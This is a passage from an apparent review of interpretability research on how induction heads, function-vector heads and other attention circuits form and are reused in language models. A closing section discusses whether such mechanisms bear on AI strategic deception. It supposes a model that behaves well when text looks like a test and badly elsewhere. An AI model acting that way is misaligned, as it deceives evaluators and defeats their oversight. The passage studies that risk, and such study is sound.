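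The formula is less accurate outside its own range. The small models from 2022 saw about a million tokens per update in contexts of 8,192 tokens. For those settings, the formula puts the phase change at roughly 360 updates, or less than 400 million tokens, but it came at 1 to 3 billion. The learning rate in those models was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may have delayed the change, and the formula has no term for the learning rate. It is better treated as a summary of how batch and context size affect the timing than as a general law.

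Whether induction heads form depends on how often text is repeated in the training data. Aoyama and colleagues found none in models trained with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. When they instead kept batch and context size fixed and reduced the share of texts that contained a repeated word pair, the heads started to form at about the same time but ended up weaker.

They then separated two properties of repetition. Frequency, $p_A$, is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, as the second A does in A B … A. Reliability, $p_B$, is the chance that B follows again. The researchers generated text with 60 different combinations of the two and trained a small model on each. The boundary between success and failure was close to

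$$p_B=0.156\,p_A^{-0.378}$$

If one token in ten is such a repeat, B has to follow about 37 per cent of the time. If only one in a hundred is, the figure rises to 89 per cent. (These models used contexts of 64 tokens, so the exact numbers may not apply to longer texts.)

Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed on a text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not on one with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, even though both contain the same number of repeated pairs. This makes sense, because a head that copied B on the second text would be wrong nine times out of ten.

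Repetition alone was still not enough. In models trained on artificial languages where the next word didn't depend on the current one, no head passed the prefix-matching test, even when repeats were frequent and reliable. Other measures showed partial signs of induction in those models, so the result depends somewhat on the test. Near the boundary between conditions that produce induction heads and conditions that don't, heads formed only in models trained on the artificial language most like a natural one, which had word categories and a few very common words.

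### A gradual cause behind an abrupt jump

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, simplified the problem enough to analyse it mathematically. Their transformer has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs. Every prompt lists items with their labels, then repeats one item, and the model has to give that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors, so the model can't memorise pairs.

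The model has $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the dimension of the vectors, but Muşat and colleagues proved that training moves them along only 19 directions. They describe each direction by one number, called a pseudo-parameter. Three of these become large during training and together form an induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the query attend to the label that carries the matching item, and the third copies that label to the output. When the researchers let only these three change, the induction head formed in almost the same way and slightly faster, so it does not need the other 16 to form.

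A simpler calculation shows how parts that depend on one another can produce a sudden jump. Suppose that a circuit has three parts with strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$, and that the loss falls in proportion to $abc$. Training then strengthens $a$ at the rate $bc$, and likewise for the others. If all three start at the same small value $x$, they grow at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x^2$$

Going from 0.01 to 0.1 takes 90 units of time, and going from 0.1 to 0.5 takes only 8 more. Nothing special happens at the moment of the jump. The actual dynamics are less symmetrical. Muşat and colleagues proved that their three numbers always emerge in a fixed order.

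They also proved that the total time grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the list of items roughly quadruples the time. Aoyama and colleagues saw induction heads form after fewer updates when contexts were longer, but their models trained on ordinary text, where a longer context also supplies more tokens per update and more repeated pairs. In the artificial task, the model gets feedback on only one answer per list, however long, so extra items mostly add distractors.

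The proofs depend on strong assumptions. All weights start at zero, every update uses the entire distribution of possible prompts, and the layers keep their outputs in separate parts of the residual stream. The proofs about order and timing also assume that only the three numbers can change. The proofs show that a standard training rule can produce an induction head under these conditions, but not that language models form induction heads the same way.

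*Mechanistic Data Attribution* approaches the question from real text. It estimates how much each training sample contributes to a head's behaviour:

$$I(z)=-\nabla_\theta L(z)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta f$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of that head alone, $L(z)$ is the loss on sample $z$, and $f$ measures how well the head does induction. $H$ describes the curvature of the loss around the current weights. A sample gets a high score if learning from it would change the weights in a direction that improves induction.

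These scores are only estimates, so the researchers checked them by retraining four Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters. When they ignored the highest-scoring samples, which made up at most 10 per cent of the total, the induction heads formed later or were weaker. Repeating those samples made the heads form faster. Ignoring or repeating random samples had almost no effect. The top samples were highly repetitive: XML files, LaTeX documents, computer code, database rows and strings of gibberish such as "AczgAczgAczg".

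Influential samples were spread evenly over the window of training that the researchers examined, with no burst of such text before the jump. Samples from earlier or later in the window also had an effect when moved into the middle of the jump. The induction score still rose when the model was not trained on 95 per cent of the samples in the window. The researchers conclude that the heads develop through steady accumulation, and that repetitive text changes only the speed. Because calculating influence takes so much computation, they did it only for a window around the jump, so the results don't show that text from the very start of training contributes in the same way. The evidence does fit the explanation that the mechanism's parts depend on one another, which would allow steady training to produce an abrupt change.

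The samples that sped up the formation of induction heads also improved the models' use of context, as measured by a variant of the token-loss difference, and removing those samples made it worse. This links induction heads to the use of context during training, which the 2022 ablations could not do because they were run on trained models. However, repetitive text may also teach a model other ways of using context, and a measure that improves with copying can't separate their effects from those of induction heads.

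The study also generated artificial training text from the patterns it had found in the 14-million-parameter model. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10 to 16 per cent in models of four sizes. In the largest model, it worked better than artificial text based on that model's own influential samples. What helps the circuit form seems to depend little on model size, which agrees with the formula from Aoyama and colleagues.

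### Not a single transition

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) found that attention heads do not simply take on their final roles at the phase change in three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its 7 billion parameters for any one token.

Xu compared induction heads with attention sinks, which are heads that attend mainly to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. The table gives the number of training tokens, in billions, at the first checkpoint that met each condition. The last column is the number of induction heads in both the earliest and the final set, divided by the number in either set.

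| Model | At least three induction heads | At least half of all heads are sinks | Overlap of early and final induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 | 300 | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 23 | 264 | 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 | 419 | 0.29 |

Attention sinks took more than 11 times as many training tokens to form as induction heads did in OLMo, and more than 21 times as many in OLMoE. The share of heads that were sinks jumped from 7 to 70 per cent between two neighbouring checkpoints in OLMo, but rose gradually in OLMoE. So induction heads and sinks form in separate events, and sinks don't always form abruptly.

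The induction figures are upper limits, because Xu used only ten checkpoints per model and OLMoE's earliest available checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens. In Pythia, the share of sinks had already passed 10 per cent at the checkpoint where induction heads first met the threshold. The previous checkpoint was at about 1 billion tokens, so these data can't show whether the sinks or the induction heads came first. In a separate check at step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, Pythia's strongest induction head was already well above the threshold.

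The low overlap in the last column is perhaps more surprising. The two strongest early induction heads in OLMoE attended to the correct position over 150 times as much as to a typical one, but by the end of training these ratios had fallen to 3 and 1. Other heads became induction heads later. In OLMo, heads joined the group but none left. In contrast, no head that became a sink ever stopped being one. Ablation showed that former induction heads no longer contributed to induction if they had become sinks, but still contributed if they had come to attend to an earlier copy of the current token, presumably because finding that copy is one step of induction.

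The induction circuit's function is thus more stable than the set of components that perform it. Within the first 2 per cent of training, Xu's test identified about two thirds of the final induction heads, but in Pythia and OLMoE it also identified strong heads that later stopped acting as induction heads.

### Inherited circuits

Which heads become induction heads also varies between training runs. Fittschen and colleagues trained a model with 144 heads three times from the same initial layer weights, changing only the data order, the tokenizer and the initial token embeddings. All three models formed induction heads, but no head had that role in more than one of them.

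A short phase of earlier training, called pre-pretraining, makes it predictable which heads become induction heads. Researchers train a model on one body of text, reset everything tied to its vocabulary, and then train it on another. Fittschen and colleagues used English, German, Turkish, sequences of grammatical labels (such as "noun" and "verb"), or an artificial language of nested and crossing brackets for the first phase, and always used English for the main training. Models that had first seen English or grammatical labels kept their induction heads in almost the same places, with an average overlap between runs of 0.83 and 0.87. The induction heads common to all three runs were exactly the ones that had formed in the first phase.

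The inherited circuit accounts for most of the benefit. After 30 million words of English, the researchers compared a model that had gone through the first phase on English with one that had not. They copied parts of the first model's weights into a fresh model before the main training, and separately replaced those parts of the first model with random weights. The table gives the percentage of the original improvement in perplexity that each model kept.

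| Parts | Copied into a fresh model | Randomised in the original |
|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 14 | 30 |
| First layer and six random heads | 37 | 28 |
| First layer and the six circuit heads | 79 | 6 |
| Six circuit heads only | 15 | 59 |

The six heads do little without the first layer because they depend on information it writes to the residual stream. A general improvement in the weights can't explain the pattern, since random heads from the same layers recover less than half as much. The hand-written circuit gave the full improvement.

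Most of the advantage had disappeared by the time models that started from random weights formed their own induction heads, after about 15 to 30 million words. After 300 million words, training on English first improved perplexity by less than 1 per cent, which was within the noise, while training on the bracket language first still improved it by 3 per cent. The model formed no induction heads while training on brackets, so this improvement must have another cause.

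A model can inherit the positions of its induction heads and still change them later. Fittschen and colleagues compared head positions after 100 million words (about 140 million tokens) of the main training, whereas Xu followed models over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. A head that starts with the induction role may keep it through a short run and lose it in a long one.

Induction heads form early in every model, but this is not strong evidence that they are general-purpose, because a rule can appear early and everywhere simply by being easy to learn and often useful. Models learn which token usually follows which even earlier, and associations like "Obama" after "Barack" apply only to particular words. The inherited circuits are better evidence. First training on German or Turkish text lowered perplexity on 10 million words of English by 35 and 37 per cent, compared with 45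 per cent for English itself, although the model had lost its old vocabulary entirely. The circuit also forms faster on gibberish, which also supports generality. Neither result fits a collection of rules about particular words, but they don't show how much a large finished model relies on the circuit, or that its other abilities form in a similar way.

### From induction heads to function-vector heads

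Function-vector heads formed later and more gradually than induction heads in seven Pythia models whose heads Yin and Steinhardt scored at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2 billion tokens), and function-vector heads at around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens). Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while function-vector scores kept rising until the end of training.

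Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared, well before strong function-vector heads did, and kept improving throughout training. Something other than strong function-vector heads must support few-shot learning at first, and induction heads are the obvious candidate. Ablating induction heads in larger models had little effect on few-shot accuracy, but those experiments used fully trained models, so they can't rule this out. Repeating them on a checkpoint from partway through training, such as step 8,000, would test this directly.

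Yin and Steinhardt also tracked individual heads during training. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had started with induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head showed the reverse change.

One explanation is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. A model first learns to copy from earlier in the prompt, and some of the heads that do this later learn to encode the task instead, which is harder but more useful for few-shot prediction. This fits the evidence that induction heads appear first and that function-vector heads tend to be in slightly deeper layers. It doesn't explain the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training.

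The fact that induction heads turn into function-vector heads, and not the reverse, adds little support. Function-vector heads hardly exist before step 16,000. Most induction heads have formed long before then, so heads had little opportunity to change in the opposite direction. Heads also lose the induction pattern in other ways. In Xu's models, some induction heads turned into sinks and others into heads that detect duplicates, so turning into a function-vector head may be just one of several possible changes.

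The other explanation is that function-vector heads keep performing induction while also doing something else, and that their induction scores fall only because their attention is split between these functions. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing function-vector heads greatly reduces few-shot accuracy even when they keep the ones that also have high induction scores. But they kept only the heads with the very highest induction scores, and most function-vector heads rank just below those. The removed heads could still have been doing a fair amount of induction, which weakens the objection.

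The model that Şahin and colleagues trained with little pressure to copy still developed function-vector heads, so strong token copying doesn't seem to be a necessary first stage. But one of its heads kept the matching step of induction. A head that moves from induction to the function-vector role may therefore keep attending to whatever followed a similar position, while the information it copies from there changes from a token to a task. This would be a form of the early-version explanation in which only the head's output changes. Researchers could test this by measuring a head's attention and output separately throughout training, using both few-shot prompts and random tokens.

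Concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word, may develop in a similar way. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* reports that some of the strongest concept heads in OLMo-2-7b had high token-copying scores earlier in training. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, where the two kinds of copying are also least separate at the end of training. The published training histories cover only the top four heads of each kind in each model, so they can't show how common the change is.

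If such changes are common, a general copying mechanism is the starting point for more abstract ones. But the cause of the later step is much less clear than the cause of the first. The formula for batch and context size, the boundary for repeated pairs and the tests with influential samples all concern induction heads or the previous-token heads that support them. Reliable repetition in text is enough to explain why a model learns to copy, but it doesn't obviously explain why a head would come to represent "antonym" or "capital of".

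## Whether different tasks share the same components

A mechanism that forms early and can copy any token may still serve only one task. To find out whether it serves several, researchers have to work out how a model solves two different tasks and compare the components it uses. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) was the first direct test of this for a whole circuit, the set of components that together produce a behaviour.

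### Naming a recipient and naming a colour

One task is to name the recipient in a sentence. A prompt mentions Matthew and Robert, then ends with "Robert gave a ring to", and the right answer is "Matthew". The other task is to answer a question about coloured objects. After one worked example, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model must give the colour of the pencil.

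Merullo and colleagues mapped both circuits in GPT-2 Medium with path patching, a form of activation patching in which the replaced output can affect only one chosen set of later components. They worked backwards from the answer, first finding the heads that influence it directly and then the heads that influence those.

In the name task, induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "Robert" has occurred before. Inhibition heads bring this information to the last position, where it shifts the mover heads' attention away from "Robert". Mover heads copy whatever they attend to, so they copy "Matthew" instead. A negative mover head also lowers the score of "Robert" directly.

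The colour task begins with the same kind of detection, here of the second "pencil". Content-gatherer heads then direct the mover heads' attention towards the right word, rather than away from a wrong one, and the mover heads copy "blue".

Taking the most important 2 per cent of heads for each task gave 32 heads in all, 25 of which were in both circuits. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover head were only in the name circuit, and three content-gatherer heads were only in the colour circuit. The overlap, as a share of all the heads in either circuit, is

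$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}=\frac{25}{25+4+3}\approx 0.78$$

GPT-2 Medium was much worse at colours than at names. Its answer was always one of the three colours in the question, but was right only 49.6 per cent of the time. The inhibition heads were active on these prompts, but they attended to all the colours, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues therefore made the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head split their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, with no new mistakes.

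This intervention tests whether the later heads respond as they do in the name task. It is not a way to improve the model, because the experimenter has to know the answer to aim the heads. Redirecting the negative mover head alone raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent, as expected for a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Redirecting only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5 per cent. This result is more informative because their direct effect on the answer is too small to explain the gain, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit.

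Other tasks overlap less. When GPT-2 Medium completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, it relies on 18 components, only three of which are in the name circuit and four in the colour circuit. For naming a country's capital, the overlap is four of 16 components, all of them mover heads. Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because it seemed to need a similar strategy to the name task, so 78 per cent is not an estimate of how much two arbitrary tasks share.

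The overlap also shrank in larger models. Of the ten most important heads for each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Four of GPT-2 XL's top heads for the names task still acted as mover heads on the colours task, and one acted as a negative mover head, but other heads mattered more on that task. A large model may have several heads for the same job and rely on different ones for different tasks.

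Two tasks can also appear to share a mechanism only because their answers have the same format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes this about its own comparison of two yes-or-no tasks, where the common heads might be weighing evidence or only producing the answer. The name and colour tasks have a similar problem, because both end by copying a word from the prompt. That could explain why they share mover heads, but not why the inhibition heads can control the mover heads in both.

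### Successor heads

Some heads have jobs that researchers can describe without reference to any one task. Successor heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, identify them from the model's weights, without running any prompts. They take a token's starting vector $e(t)$, pass it through the first MLP and the head's output-value matrices, and convert the result into token scores:

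$$s(t)=U\,W_O W_V\,\mathrm{MLP}_0\big(e(t)\big)$$

To count as a successor head, an attention head must pass a test for more than half of the tokens in eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, number words, days, months and letters. For "Monday", the head passes if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. Gould and colleagues found successor heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters, but some models they tried, such as GPT-2 Large, have none.

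These heads seem to use features shared across sequences rather than a separate rule for each item and the next. The representations of "2", "32", "second" and "February" share a feature that stands for a last digit of 2. In Pythia-1.4B, subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 makes the head produce "eighth", the word after "seventh". This arithmetic worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 per cent for months, counting only changes to a larger digit. It failed for days and letters, so the head must also use other information.

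Gould and colleagues tested for causal effects on 64 passages in which the next token continues a numbered list, such as "(B" after an earlier "(A)". They removed each head's direct contribution to the output, one head at a time. Removing the successor head's contribution had the largest effect in all 64 passages.

On ordinary text, the same head also performs other tasks. Succession accounted for 33 per cent of the head's improvement to predictions, and completing acronyms accounted for another 11 per cent. In an overlap study, this head would count as a shared component if it appeared in the circuits for both counting and acronyms, even though the two tasks have no obvious algorithm in common.

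Successor heads also vary in the range of sequences they cover. The definition of a successor head did not include Roman numerals, but the Pythia heads increment them well. The head in the original Llama-7B does not. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) reports that one head in GPT-2 Small correctly increments 87 per cent of the numerals from 1 to 97 and 91 per cent of number words. It responds to a month with the next rank instead of the next month.

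### Retrieval heads

A retrieval head finds a requested piece of information in a long text and copies it into the answer. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), Wu, Wang and colleagues detected these heads by hiding a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park inside up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text, then asking the model about the best thing to do in the city. Each time the model writes a token from the hidden sentence, a head gets credit if it attends most to that same token in the text. A head that gets credit for nine of ten tokens scores 0.9.

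In models from four families, only about 3 to 6 per cent of heads had a retrieval score above 0.1. Removing the 50 highest-scoring heads, around 5 per cent of the total, brought every model's score on the hidden-sentence test below 50 out of 100, while removing random heads lowered scores much less. Without its retrieval heads, a model still wrote fluent sentences but made up the answer.

The damage was also selective. In Mistral-7B, removing retrieval heads lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1 per cent. On exam questions and maths problems, it did a lot of harm when the model wrote out its reasoning, and almost none when the model gave only an answer. Wu and colleagues explain that written reasoning has to refer back to the question and to earlier steps, whereas a direct answer can come from knowledge stored in the weights. (A model that is already bad at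 answering maths problems directly also has little accuracy to lose.)

The detection test does not clearly separate retrieval heads from induction heads. Once the model has written "eating a", an ordinary induction head can find the same words in the hidden sentence, attend to "sandwich" and get credit for it. Finding the start of the sentence is harder, because the question does not repeat the text before it, but that step accounts for only a few of the tokens scored. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) scores heads in essentially the same way. Scoring only the first copied token would better identify heads that do more than continue a repetition.

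### Copy-suppression heads

A copy-suppression head reduces a model's tendency to repeat earlier words. When GPT-2 Small processes "All's fair in love and", its earlier layers predict a second "love". The head detects this prediction, attends to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the main role of one head in the eleventh of the model's twelve layers.

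They tested the description on ordinary web text by deleting everything the head does except copy suppression. If $D_{\text{kept}}$ is how far the model's predictions then move from the original ones, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ is how far they move when the head's direct contribution is replaced with its average, the share of the head's effect that the description explains is

$$1-\frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}=0.769$$

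This is more convincing than a test on one task because it covers what the head does on a broad range of text and leaves only 23 per cent unexplained.

Narrower studies had described the same head in several different ways. On the name task, it lowers the score of the correct name, even though it is part of the circuit that performs the task. On repeated random tokens, it acts as an anti-induction head, lowering the score of the token that an induction head would predict. It ranked highest among the heads in GPT-2 Small on both measures. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reconsidered the idea that heads like this protect factual answers by suppressing false statements in the prompt, and found that the heads had only a limited ability to identify such statements. That fits a general mechanism that suppresses copying whether or not the copied statement is true.

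Copy suppression also makes ablation harder to interpret. If researchers remove the heads that copy the correct name, the suppression heads have less to suppress, so performance drops less than it otherwise would. In the name task, two suppression heads accounted for 39 per cent of this compensation, as measured by McDougall and colleagues. Comparing circuits by ablation could therefore miss an important head.

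*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found that Pythia models develop copying before suppression, so early in training they tend to predict the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 32 per cent of the time, well below chance, even though its predictions of ordinary text were improving. The head that later suppresses the repeated name was hardly attending to it yet. Copying that head's final weights into the early model recovered between 35 and 68 per cent of the total improvement in the preference for the correct name, depending on model size, which shows that the trained head can do much of its job even when the rest of the model is at an early stage of training.

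### Parts that every task needs

The main objection to the overlap studies is that two circuits may share a component only because the model needs it for everything. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* on two Gemma 2 models with 2 billion parameters each, two Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion each, and Qwen3-4B. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions.

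They estimated the importance of every component on 1,000 examples of each task, using EAP-IG and RelP, two methods that approximate activation patching. A task's circuit consists of the components that rank in the top 10 per cent on at least half of that task's examples. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and another from individual MLP neurons.

Next, they removed each circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap for $A$ is

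$$G_A=\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and removing any one of the other circuits lowers it by 59. The gap is then one point, so the addition circuit is hardly specific to addition. The table gives the average gaps and, for a typical example, the share of important components that belong to the circuit for its task.

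| Parts | Method | Share in the task's circuit | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are stable across examples of a task but not specific to that task. They overlap heavily even between addition and science questions. Neuron circuits barely overlap between tasks, except between the two ARC sets, but few of the same neurons recur across examples of a task. These results held when Li and Subramani replaced the removed outputs with averages instead of zeros.

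One reason for the overlap is that some components process input that several others use. The formula for successor heads and the analysis of the copy-suppression head both include the first MLP, because both heads read a token's representation after that MLP has processed it. Removing the first MLP would presumably break both counting and copy suppression, but that would show only that both depend on its output, not that they share an algorithm.

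A single component can also contain separate parts for separate tasks. Each MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B has 8,192 neurons. If addition used 200 of them and science questions used a different 200, removing the block would damage both tasks, even though no neuron served both. The neuron results suggest that this kind of separation is common.

Li and Subramani conclude that earlier studies, including the one by Merullo and colleagues, did not distinguish tasks that share an algorithm from tasks that only need the same components. They are right about the overlap figure, but their own experiment tests MLP blocks much better than attention heads. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuits contain about 24 components, over 90 per cent of them MLP blocks. Any two selections of 22 blocks out of 26 share at least 18, so a large overlap is unavoidable. Removing that many blocks probably leaves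 the model unable to do anything, which makes the gap close to zero whatever the attention heads do. The EAP-IG circuits in Llama and Qwen contain more heads, but also more than half of each model's MLP blocks. Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads, and GPT-2 Medium has 384 of those, so an overlap of 25 heads was not inevitable.

The RelP results partly avoid this problem, but removing a RelP circuit of heads and MLP blocks did only slightly more damage than removing random components, so there was little damage to compare between tasks. RelP and EAP-IG also often identify different components as important. Their circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

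In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and only three were attention heads. One is an attention sink, with 76 per cent of its attention on the opening marker. Another puts 74 per cent of its attention on the body of the prompt, often on the tokens that matter most, such as the digits in an addition problem or the names in the name task. This head might perform a general operation that gathers relevant information, but its attention alone is not enough to establish this. Repeating the experiment but removing only attention heads would be a fairer test of reuse.

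### Separating a shared algorithm from a shared need

Evidence about what a head computes is more useful than a count of shared components. If two tasks use a common algorithm, the head should perform the same operation on the same kind of input in both. The first MLP might pass this test too, so it also matters which tasks still work after the head is removed. Removing a component that every task depends on should damage them all. The head's output should also do the same job when an experimenter transfers it from one task to the other.

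Three induction heads in GPT-2 Medium contribute to the name, colour and year tasks. In the year task, they attend from the second "17" to "32", which followed the first "17". In the name task, induction heads help identify the name to avoid, and in the colour task they help locate the object being asked about. In all three tasks, the heads attend to what followed an earlier match, but later components use the result differently.

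Removing token induction heads from Llama-2-7b ruined its copying of nonsense but largely spared translation. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models with 1.7 billion parameters a built-in copying head. On repeated sequences of 128 random tokens, these models had four strong induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. The modified models also copied better. If ordinary models needed most of their induction heads for something other than copying, a separate copying head should not have replaced so many of them.

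The transfer evidence for induction heads is more indirect. The hand-written circuit helped a new model predict English, which shows that the mechanism works outside the model it came from. A more direct test would be to insert an induction head's output from the name task, where it marks a word to avoid, into the colour task, where it should mark a word to look up.

For function-vector heads, by contrast, transfer results are much stronger evidence than appearance across many tasks. Their appearance across tasks is weak evidence because researchers select these heads for their average effect over many tasks. In the transfer results, the antonym and French vectors each make a model perform their own task in unrelated sentences. A component that only kept the residual stream readable for later layers could not do this, because its output would not specify which task to perform.

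It is less clear that removing these heads causes selective damage. Removing them sharply lowers few-shot accuracy, but in the 3-billion-parameter models that Kapl and colleagues trained, it also raised the loss on ordinary text. That may be because ordinary text contains implicit tasks, or because the heads have other functions. Researchers could compare how much removing the heads hurts performance on a list of countries and capitals and on a plain sentence that asks for the same capital. If the heads mainly identify tasks from examples, performance should fall much more on the list.

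The heads may also work more uniformly than their output, which changes with the task and the format, would suggest. They could use one algorithm to read a task from examples, or several that happen to share the same heads, just as the successor head in Pythia-1.4B handles both counting and acronyms. To show that the heads turn examples into task information in the same way for antonyms and for capitals, researchers would need to look more closely at the heads' inputs, not only at the effects of their outputs.

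### Recurrence in other models and on other data

A component that forms in many separately trained models is probably a good solution to a common problem, even if it belongs to different circuits in different models. Successor heads occur in three model families and retrieval heads in four. Copy suppression is prominent in GPT-2 Small and Medium, and weaker in Pythia.

Whole circuits seem to vary more. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a way to test whether two models solve a task in the same way without requiring a description of the method. They create variants of a model that use the same algorithm by altering the parts that play no role in the task. Then they check whether the model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. A score of 1 means the comparison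 cannot distinguish the two models, and 0 means it always can.

The test was checked on six transformers programmed by hand to detect whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sorted the numbers and two counted them. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

On the name task, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit analyses, which found that the two families solve the task differently. But models in one family also share their training data and much of their design, which could make their representations similar for other reasons. To rule this out, Sun and Toneva would need two families known to solve a task in the same way.

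Most of this evidence comes from transformers trained on language. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* also found heads with a consistent role in recall tasks in state-space and hybrid models. Copy suppression develops on non-language data too. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found it in small transformers trained to sort lists, where one head copies the next item and another adjusts the result by suppressing copies. This division of labour is similar to the one in GPT-2, but it must be implemented differently because the two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head cannot respond to what the copying head has written.

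## What general mechanisms show about heuristics, learned optimizers and deception

The narrow-rules account bears on deception through an argument with four steps:

1. A language model is only a bundle of narrow rules, each tied to particular inputs.
2. Strategic deception needs general machinery, because a deceptive model has to recognise unfamiliar situations and pursue the same aim in all of them.
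3. Narrow rules cannot supply that machinery.
4. So a language model is unlikely to deceive strategically.

Induction heads and function vectors are evidence against the claim that a model contains only narrow rules. An induction head copies tokens regardless of what they are, and the same few heads supply function vectors for many tasks. If the claim is false, any argument that relies on it fails, though the argument's conclusion may still be true for other reasons.

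The claim that narrow rules can't supply general mechanisms also depends on the strong form of the account. The weak form allows combinations of rules that amount to planning, so it gives no reason to expect honesty. Even the strong form allows some bad behaviour that looks like deception, because a single rule such as "be polite when the text looks like a test" could make a model behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, without any aim behind it. The strong form excludes only deception that adapts to situations for which training supplied no rule.

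### Narrow rules in arithmetic

Arithmetic provides some of the best evidence for narrow rules. Nikankin and colleagues gave four models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J) simple problems such as "226 − 68 =" and examined individual MLP neurons. Many of the neurons that mattered respond to one numerical pattern. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B activates on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers in the problem, and often pass information to later layers instead of promoting an answer.

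Rules this crude can still combine to give an exact answer. Suppose one neuron favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers from 140 to 160, and a third favours answers that end in 8. 158 is the only answer that all three favour, while 148 and 168 each have the support of two. The real models use far more neurons, and each adds only a little to the score of the right answer.

Llama 3 8B could do most of its arithmetic with about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent, in each middle or late layer. Of these neurons, 91 per cent fitted one of the patterns that the researchers had defined. The researchers then removed all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the pattern, and usually by less on other problems. The drop may be moderate because neurons for several other patterns still favour the right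 answer.

These rules also seem to be the main method from early on. The analysis of Pythia 6.9B started at step 23,000 of training, the earliest checkpoint that was good at arithmetic. At every stage from there on, removing 25 neurons per layer that matched a given problem brought accuracy close to zero, while removing random arithmetic neurons did much less damage. The final set of rules built up gradually, whereas Pythia's induction heads appear quite suddenly at around step 1,000. One model can therefore contain both kinds of mechanism and develop them in very different ways.

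The neuron labels are approximate, since a neuron needed only a 60 per cent overlap with a pattern to count as matching it. All four models also read a number like 226 as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the methods taught in school go digit by digit, so a model that reads numbers as separate digits might use a different method.

### Comparing 110 centimetres with 1.2 metres

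*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" An exact method would convert both lengths to the same unit. On a logarithmic scale (to base 10), the difference between two quantities is

$$M=(\log r_1-\log r_2)+(\log s_1-\log s_2)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numbers and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the sizes of the units. Here the numbers contribute 1.96 and the units −2, so $M$ is −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly larger.

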